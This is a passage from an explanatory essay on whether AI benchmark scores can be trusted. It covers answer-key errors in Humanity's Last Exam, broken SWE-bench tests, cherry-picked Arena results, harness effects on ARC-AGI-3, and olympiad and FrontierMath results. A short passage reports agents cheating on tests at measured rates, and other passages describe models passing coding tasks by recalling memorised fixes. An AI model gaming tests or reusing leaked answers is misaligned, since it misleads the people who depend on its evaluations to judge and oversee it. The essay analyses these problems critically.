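In 2025, FutureHouse used independent experts and one of its AI tools for searching scientific literature to check the official answers to 321 chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the rest depended on interpretation. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, but scientists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, and the element may not be a gas. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

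The exam's makers replied with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Counting every answer that at least one expert disputed raised the figure to 25%, close to FutureHouse's. They argued that one reviewer can miss a decades-old paper that establishes the answer, and that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't look up.

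The point about multiple reviewers is good, but the one about unpublished experience is weaker, because nobody can confirm an answer key that rests on it, and the exam's answers were supposed to be unambiguous and easy to verify. Even 18% is a high rate for an exam meant to measure expertise. *HLE-Verified* (2026) sorts the exam's defects into faults in the question, the answer and the worked solution. Some problems do not contain enough information to determine an answer, and later theoretical results have invalidated others.

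For the whole exam, the makers estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4%, based on an audit of 200 questions by students at top American universities. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 20%. These errors hardly mattered when the best models scored 8%, but they will matter a great deal if scores approach 80%, because many of the remaining "failures" could then be correct answers. The makers plan to move researchers to HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated version, when models reach that level.

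### Faulty tests of programs

Each SWE-bench task gives a model a bug report and the project's code from before the bug was fixed. The model changes the code without seeing the tests that will be run on it. Some tests check that the bug is gone, and others check that everything else still works. The tasks come from 12 public Python projects, and the tests come from the fixes that the projects' own programmers made.

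Those programmers wrote tests for one particular repair, so the tests may reject a different repair that works equally well. In one task, the hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so a model that solves the problem with a function of any other name will fail. In another, the original repair fixed three bugs and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

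OpenAI had tried to remove such tasks in 2024, when experts reviewed 1,699 tasks to select the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. For its 2026 audit, it re-examined 138 of the 500, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

That rate applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full test, still well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI estimated. If no system could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The record at the time of the audit was 80.9%.

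Some systems did pass tasks of this kind, which is itself a reason to doubt their scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of Django, the software involved, had introduced this parameter, so it was relying on knowledge of how the real programmers had later changed the code. The model may not have solved all 31 from memory, but together they are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the top score had risen in the previous six months.

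OpenAI looked for leaks more widely by using GPT-5 to question three models about each task, for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of some original repairs or descriptions. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash recalled the bug report and the exact change to one line of code. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

OpenAI competes with Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.5 held the record, but it also published evidence against its own model, and anyone can compare its examples with the public code. The evidence does not show how many tasks each model had memorised, so nobody can use it to calculate a corrected score. Claude Opus 5.5's results in Liu and Han's runs may also reflect memorisation, because cutting off web access stops a model from looking up a repair but not from reproducing one it has memorised.

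In February 2026 OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, where its checks had found fewer leaks and no model that reproduced a complete fix word for word. After later auditing that test too, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Human engineers judged 249 tasks broken, while AI agents working with a researcher found 200.

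Faults in SWE-bench Pro can also raise scores, because some tests check too little and let incomplete repairs pass. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a system that passed every sound task and no others would score 70%. The best system scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, whether through weak tests, good guesses or memorized solutions.

### Choosing which results to publish

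Selective reporting can also raise a developer's standing. Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots by showing people two anonymous answers and asking which they prefer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that a few companies could test many versions privately and choose which score to publish. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

Suppose that 27 versions are equally good, and that chance moves each one's rating up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high, which on the Arena's scale is like winning 53% of votes against an equally good model. This small advantage can change the order of the leading models because their ratings are often close. Real versions differ in quality, so the one with the highest rating will often be better as well as lucky. Rating the chosen version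 only on new votes would remove the upward bias. Singh and colleagues recommended limiting the number of private versions and forbidding companies to withdraw scores after submission.

Developers may also leave out some questions, often for good technical reasons. Epoch AI excludes 16 SWE-bench Verified tasks that do not run reliably on its computers, and OpenAI tested GPT-5 on only 477 of the 500, where it scored 74.9%. Its score on the full set could have been from about 71% to 76%, depending on the other 23 tasks. A gap of a point or two between that figure and a rival's score on all 500 tasks is therefore not good evidence that either model is better.

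Agents can also cheat during a test. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that cheating rates in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* for December 2026 ranged from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rate was 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

### Whether rankings and trends survive

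Even if benchmark scores are inflated, they may still rank models correctly. The best evidence for this comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set, following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models kept nearly the same order. Improvements on the old test set corresponded to larger improvements on the new one, so years of competition on the same test had evidently not just produced models that memorised it.

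GSM1k produced similar results for language models, with more exceptions. Some model families had gained several points on GSM8K from familiarity with the test and others almost none, so GSM8K scores could have misled a buyer choosing between two small models. The leading models' scores hardly differed between the two tests.

Broken tasks alone also can't explain the rise in SWE-bench Pro scores. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the improvement would be smallest if the earlier record holder, at 23.3%, passed only sound tasks and the later one, at 80.3%, passed every broken task. Even then, the share of sound tasks passed would have risen from a third to about 72%, so it at least doubled in eight months. Leaks could account for some of that rise, but OpenAI had found few of them on this test.

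Small differences at the top deserve much less trust. On 500 tasks, a system that passes 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points from chance alone. Leaks, bad tests, missing tasks and the harness add to the uncertainty. When Epoch AI upgraded its harness in February 2026, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose significantly, and its main graph now leaves out the older results. Combining the old and new scores would show a sudden improvement that did not come from the models.

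### Combining many tests

If any single test can mislead, a sensible response is to combine a large number. The best-known attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose method Ho, Denain and colleagues set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It gives each model one ability rating, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *k*. The expected score is

1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(*C* − *D*))).

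A computer finds the ratings that best fit all the known scores. For example, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model rated 140 should score 27%, one rated 150 should score 50%, and one rated 160 should score 73%. Models rated 200 and 210 should both score over 99%, so the benchmark hardly separates them and their ratings depend on harder tests. Models that took both old and new tests link the two, so the index can compare models that never took the same test.

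This largely solves saturation and limits the damage from one bad test. If a leak adds 10 points to a model's score on one of ten equally weighted tests, its average rises by only 1 point. But practice material for all ten tests could raise the average by 10 points, and that rise would look the same in the index as a real gain in ability.

Under the index's formula, a sufficiently able model scores almost 100% on any test, but errors in the answer key mean that a perfect model might score only 85% on Humanity's Last Exam. The calculation may then underestimate the model's ability. A single rating also hides differences between abilities, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at using a computer may get the same rating as one with the opposite strengths. The index is therefore more useful for following progress over several years than for choosing between this month's two best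 models.

Better questions would help more than better averaging. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write in private and trained reviewers mark, as in GDPval, its test of professional work. That is expensive, and secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find errors. FutureHouse could find the errors in Humanity's Last Exam because the questions were public. If a test's makers kept it private while it was in use, then published it with every answer when they retired it, outsiders could at least find out afterwards which scores they should not have believed.

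## How much of a score belongs to the model: the ARC-AGI tests

A developer with enough money can buy practice material for almost any exam. François Chollet designed his ARC puzzles so that practice would help as little as possible. The puzzles also provide the clearest evidence of how much a score depends on the harness, because ARC Prize has run the same model in two harnesses and published both results.

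### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argued that a machine's skill at a task is weak evidence of its intelligence. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, but designers can give a machine as much skill as they like by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data.

Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His formula averages this quantity over all the tasks that the system can learn:

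*ωθ* × Σ *p*(*C*) × *GD* / (*P* + *E*)

Here *θ* is the required level of skill and *ω* is the value of reaching it. The sum covers every course of practice *C* that gets the system to that level, weighted by its probability *p*(*C*), so a system that learns the task only some of the time gets less credit. Chollet measures the other three quantities as shares of the length of the shortest program that solves the task:

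- *P* (priors) is the share that the system's starting state already supplies.
- *E* (experience) is the relevant new information that the system receives during practice.
- *GD* (generalisation difficulty) is the share still missing for someone who has both the system's starting state and the shortest program that does perfectly in practice.

Suppose three systems end up equally good at a task whose shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. System A starts with 200 of those bits (*P* = 0.2) and receives 300 more in practice (*E* = 0.3), and *GD* is 0.5. Its ratio is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3), or 1. System B starts with the same knowledge but has to go through the practice material twice, so *E* is 0.6 and the ratio is about 0.63. System C's developers built in 900 of the 1,000 bits. At most 100 can be missing, so *GD* is at most 0.1 and the ratio is at most 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11.

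No general method can find the shortest program for every task, so nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system. ARC is a practical substitute. It limits experience by giving only a few examples of each task, and it lists the priors it assumes, such as a grasp of objects, small numbers and simple geometry.

### A puzzle worked through

An ARC puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, each with a "before" and an "after". The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting the size and every cell of the answer right. In one of the published puzzles, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. This is an invented, much smaller version, with R for red, B for blue and dots for empty cells:

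```
Example 1    R . . . B . .   becomes   . . . R B . .

Example 2    . B . . R . .   becomes   . B R . . . .

Test         . R .           becomes   ?
             . . .
             . . .
             . B .
```

Red moves three cells to the right in the first example and two to the left in the second, so the rule cannot be a fixed distance or direction. "Slide red along its row until it touches blue" fits both examples but fails on the test, where blue is in the same column as red, not the same row. A person who sees the examples as two objects coming into contact will move red down two cells. *GD* measures this kind of gap between performance on the examples and performance on the test.

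### The first two versions

Besides the public and semi-private sets, ARC Prize has a fully private set, on which contest entries run offline. The same percentage can mean different things on different sets, and a score on the public set is the least informative.

Progress in machine learning did little to raise scores on the first version, ARC-AGI-1, for most of the test's first five years. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. The 2024 contest winners reached 53.5% on the private set with test-time training, which adjusts a network on the examples in each puzzle before it answers.

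In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the 100 semi-private puzzles within a $10,000 limit on computing. With 172 times as much computing it scored 87.5%, a gain of about 12 puzzles. At the estimate of $20,000 per task mentioned earlier, the full set would have cost about $2 million. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, which Chollet's rules allowed, and later released a different version of the model.

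The higher score passed the 85% that ARC Prize had set for its Grand Prize, but the prize required an efficient, open-source solution, and o3 was neither. Chollet's formula would not have penalised o3 for the computing it used, because the formula counts information but not computing. He suggested that computing, time and energy could be added. ARC Prize has since taken cost much more seriously, and wrote in 2025 that "naked accuracy scores are marketing, not science". *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

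ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but required more steps of reasoning, so a puzzle took people about five minutes on average instead of 30 seconds. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% on the private set at $0.20 per task. By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20 per task. A company called Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% by adding software that made it check and revise its answers, which also raised the cost from $0.81 to $31 per task. ARC Prize (2025) verified the result.

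On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced that Yi-Chia Chen had won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25% on the private set. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes the award as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. ARC Prize had already promised to pay it to the best team in 2026 whatever the score, but Chen also cleared the original 85% threshold. The systems that met the challenge ran offline, and anyone can inspect their code.

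*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading entries. It used an open language model, shrunk to run on four graphics cards. Several agents separately wrote and tested programs for turning the "before" grids into the "after" grids, and another component inspected their solutions and revised the answers. The entry scored 87.22 on the contest's public leaderboard. Frieder credits that score to many complementary choices in design and training, so the model accounts for only part of it.

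Some very small systems have also scored surprisingly well. In 2025, a network with 7 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a leading language model's size, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Another, with 76,000 parameters and no training before it saw each puzzle, scored 20% on ARC-AGI-1. These results can count as successes under Chollet's definition, because the networks did a lot with very little information. But the networks can't hold a conversation or write software, which supports the warning in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

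### Overfitting on puzzles nobody leaked

In 2019 Chollet recommended that a good test avoid tasks for which developers can generate new data at will, but ARC puzzles turned out to have this weakness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how a developer can exploit it. A model writes new puzzles in the same style, solves them and checks the solutions, and the developer then trains it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the private puzzles may resemble ones the model was trained on, even though nobody has leaked them.

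ARC Prize believes that this happened with the leading models, by accident or on purpose. Its main published evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think. The puzzle files contain numbers, and ARC's usual display shows each number as a particular colour. ARC Prize's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours, but the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, both correct.

This is good evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC material, whose colour scheme had been public for years, but not that it knew any of the hidden answers. ARC Prize says it does not know how much the exposure helped. In Chollet's terms, practice on similar puzzles raises *P*, so the same score indicates less intelligence, by an unknown amount.

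A better check would test what a system can do with a rule it has found. *PotARCin* (2026) does this for ARC-AGI-1 by testing whether a solver can reuse the rule on closely related problems. For the next version of the benchmark, ARC Prize instead made the private tasks deliberately unlike the public ones.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, such as a picture of a key.

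Chollet had suggested something similar in 2019. He thought an interactive test, scored by how much feedback a solver needed, would be closer to his definition than puzzles marked right or wrong.

There are 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private games. ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each candidate game and kept only those that at least two of them finished. As with the earlier versions, ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means only that somebody can solve each one. OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average tester would score only 48% on the public set.

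The score depends on the number of actions as well as on winning. For each level, the human baseline *h* is the action count of a middling player among those who finished it, for instance the third best of five. If the machine takes *a* actions, its score for the level is

*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

and a level that it doesn't finish scores 0. Later levels count for more, with level 1 having a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. If a game has *n* levels and the machine finishes the first *k*, its score for the game is the smaller of

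(1 + 2 + … + *k*) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*) and Σ *l* × *S*ₗ / (1 + 2 + … + *n*),

where *S*ₗ is the score for level *l*. The final score is the average over all the games. Suppose a machine finishes four of a game's five levels:

| Level | Human actions | Machine actions | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 2 | 1.28 |
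| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 4 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 5.59, and dividing by 15 gives 37.3%. The upper limit for finishing four levels is 10/15, or 66.7%, so it makes no difference here. (The printed formula allows a level score of up to 1.15², or 1.32, while the text of the paper gives the maximum as 1.15. This matters only where a machine beats the human baseline.)

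Because of the squaring, a machine that won every level of every game but took twice as many actions as the baseline would score 25%. A low score therefore does not necessarily mean that a machine failed to work out the rules. The formula also counts only moves in the game, so a model can think for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

### What the official harness threw away

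When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the semi-private set. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and found that models often understood the local effect of an action but misunderstood the game as a whole. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol raised the record to 7.8%.

OpenAI found that score hard to believe, since the same model had solved an open problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blames the official harness. As OpenAI describes it, a turn went like this:

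1. The harness sent the model the current grid as text, along with a record of earlier turns.
2. The model reasoned privately and then wrote a short reply ending in an action.
3. The harness carried out the action and added the reply to the record, but discarded the private reasoning.
4. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest messages.

The test setup discarded the model's private reasoning after each turn, keeping only its moves and any notes in its replies. In a long game it cut off the early moves as well. The model therefore had to work the game out again on every turn. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarises a long record instead of cutting off the beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about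 a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just achieved. That comparison favours OpenAI because ARC Prize's official scores come from the harder semi-private games. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones in the same harness.

### The case for a common harness

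ARC Prize had good reasons to use a plain harness. It wanted to test models as it had tested people, who had not heard of the games beforehand. A programmer can also build a lot of human insight into a harness, and the score then partly measures the programmer. In one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without help and 97.1% with a harness that Duke University researchers had built after studying a few public games. In another game, which the researchers had not seen, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

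Public scores are especially easy to raise. ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves. That is one reason to be cautious about the result in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Their harness makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan moves. The method is ingenious, but the researchers also reran low-scoring games with a second model and kept the better result. Nobody can tell how general the method is without a test on hidden games.

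Retaining a model's reasoning is different, because it adds no knowledge about the games. Chollet accepted this in his reply to OpenAI. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer, provided testers report the settings and the cost. He acknowledged that letting companies use different settings could make comparisons between them less fair.

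### One model, two scores

ARC Prize adopted much of this position for OpenAI's next model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which it published in September 2026, reports semi-private scores in both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses compaction and preserves the model's reasoning between turns in a form outsiders cannot read.

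| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |

The adapter runs cost less and scored higher because the model did not have to keep rediscovering the rules. More reasoning on each turn made a large difference in the Standard harness but almost none with the adapter. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra with the adapter still scored 96.7% when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

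Constantin also corrects a comparison that many outlets, including Constantin's own, had made between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. Astra had used the adapter, while Sol had used the Standard harness. But the correction's headline understates the model's contribution. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, so the change of model added about 55 points. Switching Astra to the adapter added another 37.

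Splitting the gain in the opposite order attributes even more of it to the model. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, so it would probably have scored less on the semi-private ones. The harness would then account for at most about 30 of the 92 points, and the better model for at least 62. These figures are rough because OpenAI's July setup may have differed slightly from ARC Prize's adapter. There is also no single correct split, because a model that learns more from each move loses more when the harness discards its reasoning.

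The score with the adapter is the fairer one for comparing a machine with people, since the human testers could remember their own thoughts from one move to the next. With the adapter, Astra used about as many moves as the human baseline, or fewer. But the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 to $16 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they solved.

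The Standard harness is better for comparing models with one another, partly because every company's model gets the same treatment and partly because the adapter scores are now too close to 100% to separate the best models. By December 2026 the two harnesses also implied different rankings, according to Faisal:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
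| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

A common harness, however, favors models that write good notes for themselves, and a company whose products never require this has little reason to train for it. Gemini's 48-point gap may reflect note-taking more than the ability to learn new games.

Testing with either harness cannot rule out that a model practised on similar games. ARC Prize warned that a developer could train a model on large numbers of artificial games similar to those in the test. The best score rose from 0.5% to 99.9% in less than six months. The unusual private games make such training less effective than it was with the grids, but nobody outside a company can check what it trained its models on.

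The contest is a partial check, because entrants have to publish their code and run it offline on the private games. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. This is an impressive score on limited hardware, but these systems, unlike a general model, were built for the games. Frieder's agents, for example, kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses to consult later. The $700,000 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3 is still unclaimed.

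### A test that its makers keep replacing

ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Critics say machines can never pass a test that is replaced whenever they do well. ARC Prize replies that the series measures the "residual gap" between machines and people, so each version has to target whatever machines still can't do. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

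The charge of moving the goalposts is unfair to the individual versions of ARC-AGI. Each had a stated target, and ARC Prize did not raise the 85% bar for ARC-AGI-2 as entrants approached it. ARC Prize also said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it was not changing its standard when it repeated this after Astra's result. The ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and a definite end, which was always a good reason not to treat them as a test of everything people can learn.

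The charge is more persuasive against the series as a whole. Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". By that standard, a single such task would show that AGI has not arrived, even if the task is unimportant and machines are far better than people at nearly everything else. The result also depends on how hard the designers look, because they may run out of ideas while such tasks still exist.

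Still, if the adapter counts, each version of ARC-AGI fell faster than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before o3, ARC-AGI-2 about a year (The Decoder was already calling it effectively saturated in March 2026), and ARC-AGI-3 just over five months. This suggests that the gap between people and AI on tasks people find easy has narrowed. It may not have narrowed as quickly as the tests fell, because companies were also spending far more on AI by then and paying more attention to ARC.

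The plan for ARC-AGI-4 makes the defence somewhat harder to maintain. According to Faisal, it will target an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas. Ordinary people could learn the earlier games in a few minutes, but few of them regularly invent anything. If untrained testers cannot do the new tasks easily, the test may be a good measure of invention but will no longer measure the gap that Chollet described. ARC Prize can settle that by testing ordinary people again and publishing how many succeed and their average score. It could also announce how many failed attempts to design another such test would persuade it that the gap had closed, since Chollet's rule sets no number.

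## Whether competition results led to real discovery: mathematics

Open problems in mathematics require new ideas, so they offer a rare chance to compare performance on a surrogate, contest problems, with performance in research. A system may have seen or practised for the known solution to a contest problem, but an open problem has no known solution to leak. If high contest scores came only from shortcuts, the systems that earned them should have failed at research.

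### A prize for a major discovery

The computer scientist Edward Fredkin, whose chess prize went to Deep Blue's designers, also offered a prize for a computer that discovered a major mathematical result. Reddy acknowledged in 1988 that the criteria were less clear than for chess and that a committee led by Woody Bledsoe was still working them out. Thirty years earlier, Simon and Newell had been just as vague when they forecast that a computer would soon prove an important new theorem.

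A plausible candidate appeared in 1996, when EQP, a program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory, proved the Robbins conjecture. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins had asked whether three rules are enough to produce all of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of the rules say that order and grouping don't matter when "or" (written +) joins statements. The third, with *n*(*x*) meaning "not *x*", is

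*n*(*n*(*x* + *y*) + *n*(*x* + *n*(*y*))) = *x*.

This is easy to verify in ordinary logic. The left-hand side means "*x* or *y*, and *x* or not *y*", and since *y* can't be both true and false, *x* has to be true. The hard part was showing that every other law follows from these three, which the logician Alfred Tarski and his students had tried and failed to do.

EQP found a proof after searching through equations for about eight days. The search relied on human work, because Steve Winker had already shown that deriving one simpler condition would be enough, and McCune chose how the program searched. The proof was short enough for people to check by hand.

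People disagree about whether this was a "major" discovery. The problem was old and good mathematicians had failed to solve it, but not much else depended on the answer. In a 2021 review, Mani still credited computers with only minor discoveries. EQP also shows that a machine can solve an open problem without broad mathematical ability, since it could not have attempted most questions in a school contest.

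### The IMO Grand Challenge

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. They get six problems, each worth 7 points, in two sessions of four and a half hours. In September 2019 de Moura (2019), in *IMO Grand Challenge*, announced a challenge to build an AI that could win a gold medal. Leonardo de Moura had created Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and the challenge relied on it. The IMO Grand Challenge page proposed these conditions:

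- The AI receives each problem in Lean and has to produce a proof in Lean.
- Lean must be able to check each proof within 10 minutes, and there is no partial credit.
- The AI has the same time as a human contestant, but may use any amount of computing.
- Its code must be open-source, easy to rerun and public before the first day of the contest.
- It cannot use the internet.
- Its points would have earned a human contestant a gold medal.

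The page called these rules preliminary, but they were still more exact than those of almost any other grand challenge. An early version said that the reason for using Lean was to eliminate human judges. Commelin (2019), in *F2F*, asked whether anyone could then say why a solution deserved a gold medal. The later version says only that the rule removes ambiguity about scoring. Another early commenter joked that the AI might find a contradiction in Lean instead, which became a serious concern seven years later.

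The organisers hoped to direct research as well as measure it. In *The Aim and Timeline IMO Grand Challenge*, a discussion started by Rute (2021), Daniel Selsam said he wanted to make the challenge "the ImageNet of the 2020s". He had told Quanta Magazine (2020) that a key step in many IMO problems is to play around and look for patterns, which nobody knew how to program. Detailed formal proofs of old problems did not help much, because they were too specialised to apply to new ones. In 2022 OpenAI trained a prover in Lean that solved olympiad problems only occasionally, and the company judged it very far from matching the best students.

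### Silver, gold and full marks

The table shows the main results of 2024 and 2025. The last column lists the 2019 conditions that each system clearly did not meet.

| System | Score | Form of the proofs | Who or what checked them | Conditions not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (2024) | 28 of 42, silver level | Lean, except in geometry | Lean, then the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers | Gold, time limit, public code |
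| Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think (2025) | 35 of 42, gold level | Ordinary English | The IMO's own coordinators | Lean, public code |
| An experimental OpenAI model (2025) | 35 of 42, gold level | Ordinary English | Three former IMO medallists | Lean, public code |
| Harmonic's Aristotle (2025) | Five of six problems, gold level | Lean | Lean | Public code |

In 2024 people translated the problems into Lean for AlphaProof, as the challenge allowed. It solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others. DeepMind's four complete solutions were worth 28 points, one short of the gold threshold. The 2019 rules gave no partial credit, so reaching gold under them would have required a fifth complete solution, for a score of 35. According to a timeline by Lean, *Nature* published DeepMind's paper on the result in November 2025, sixteen months after the contest.

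The two general models of 2025 read the problems in English and kept to the contest's time limit. Each solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. The official coordinators' marks are stronger evidence than the grading OpenAI arranged for itself, but both companies published their proofs for anyone to read. Harmonic came closest to the original format, but it released Aristotle only in October, and as a service rather than as open code. In November, DeepSeek published a model that reached gold level on the same problems, but the challenge required publication before the contest.

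In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores on that year's problems, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants scored full marks. A perfect score meets the medal condition. But these announcements do not settle the 2019 challenge either, because a score cannot show whether the proofs were in Lean or the code was public beforehand.

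The challenge became outdated before anyone is known to have met it as written. Its designers had expected that a machine would need formal statements to compete at all, but language models became good enough to read the same paper as the students. Other sponsors had already moved towards ordinary language. Renshaw (2023), in *AI Math Olympiad Prize*, noted that a new $10 million prize fund used it for both problems and solutions, though it still required models to be shared publicly. Reading the original paper is arguably harder, so dropping Lean does not make the gold medals less impressive. The lack of public code matters more, because outsiders could not rerun the systems or find out how much computing they had used.

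### FrontierMath

Olympiad problems require only school mathematics, and a good student can solve them in an afternoon. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024 to test mathematics closer to research. More than 60 mathematicians wrote hundreds of new problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Each has a definite answer, such as a very large number, that a program can check and nobody is likely to guess. Epoch AI kept almost all of the problems private.

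A notable weakness of this design is that it checks only the answer, so a model can earn full credit by noticing a pattern that it cannot prove. The best models solved less than 2% of the problems at launch. A month later OpenAI announced that a preview of o3 had scored about 25%, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on the hardest tier, as mentioned earlier.

o3's 25% score became controversial in January 2025, when it emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open, and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and had no access to a separate set. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April.

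That drop does not prove that OpenAI trained on the answers, because the released o3 was a different version that used less computing power, and Epoch AI had also changed the set of problems. The arrangement was still a bad one, because a verbal promise is poor protection for a test whose value depends mainly on secrecy. The research results of 2026 make the dispute less important, since no sponsor could have supplied the answers to the research problems.

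### What a proof checker certifies

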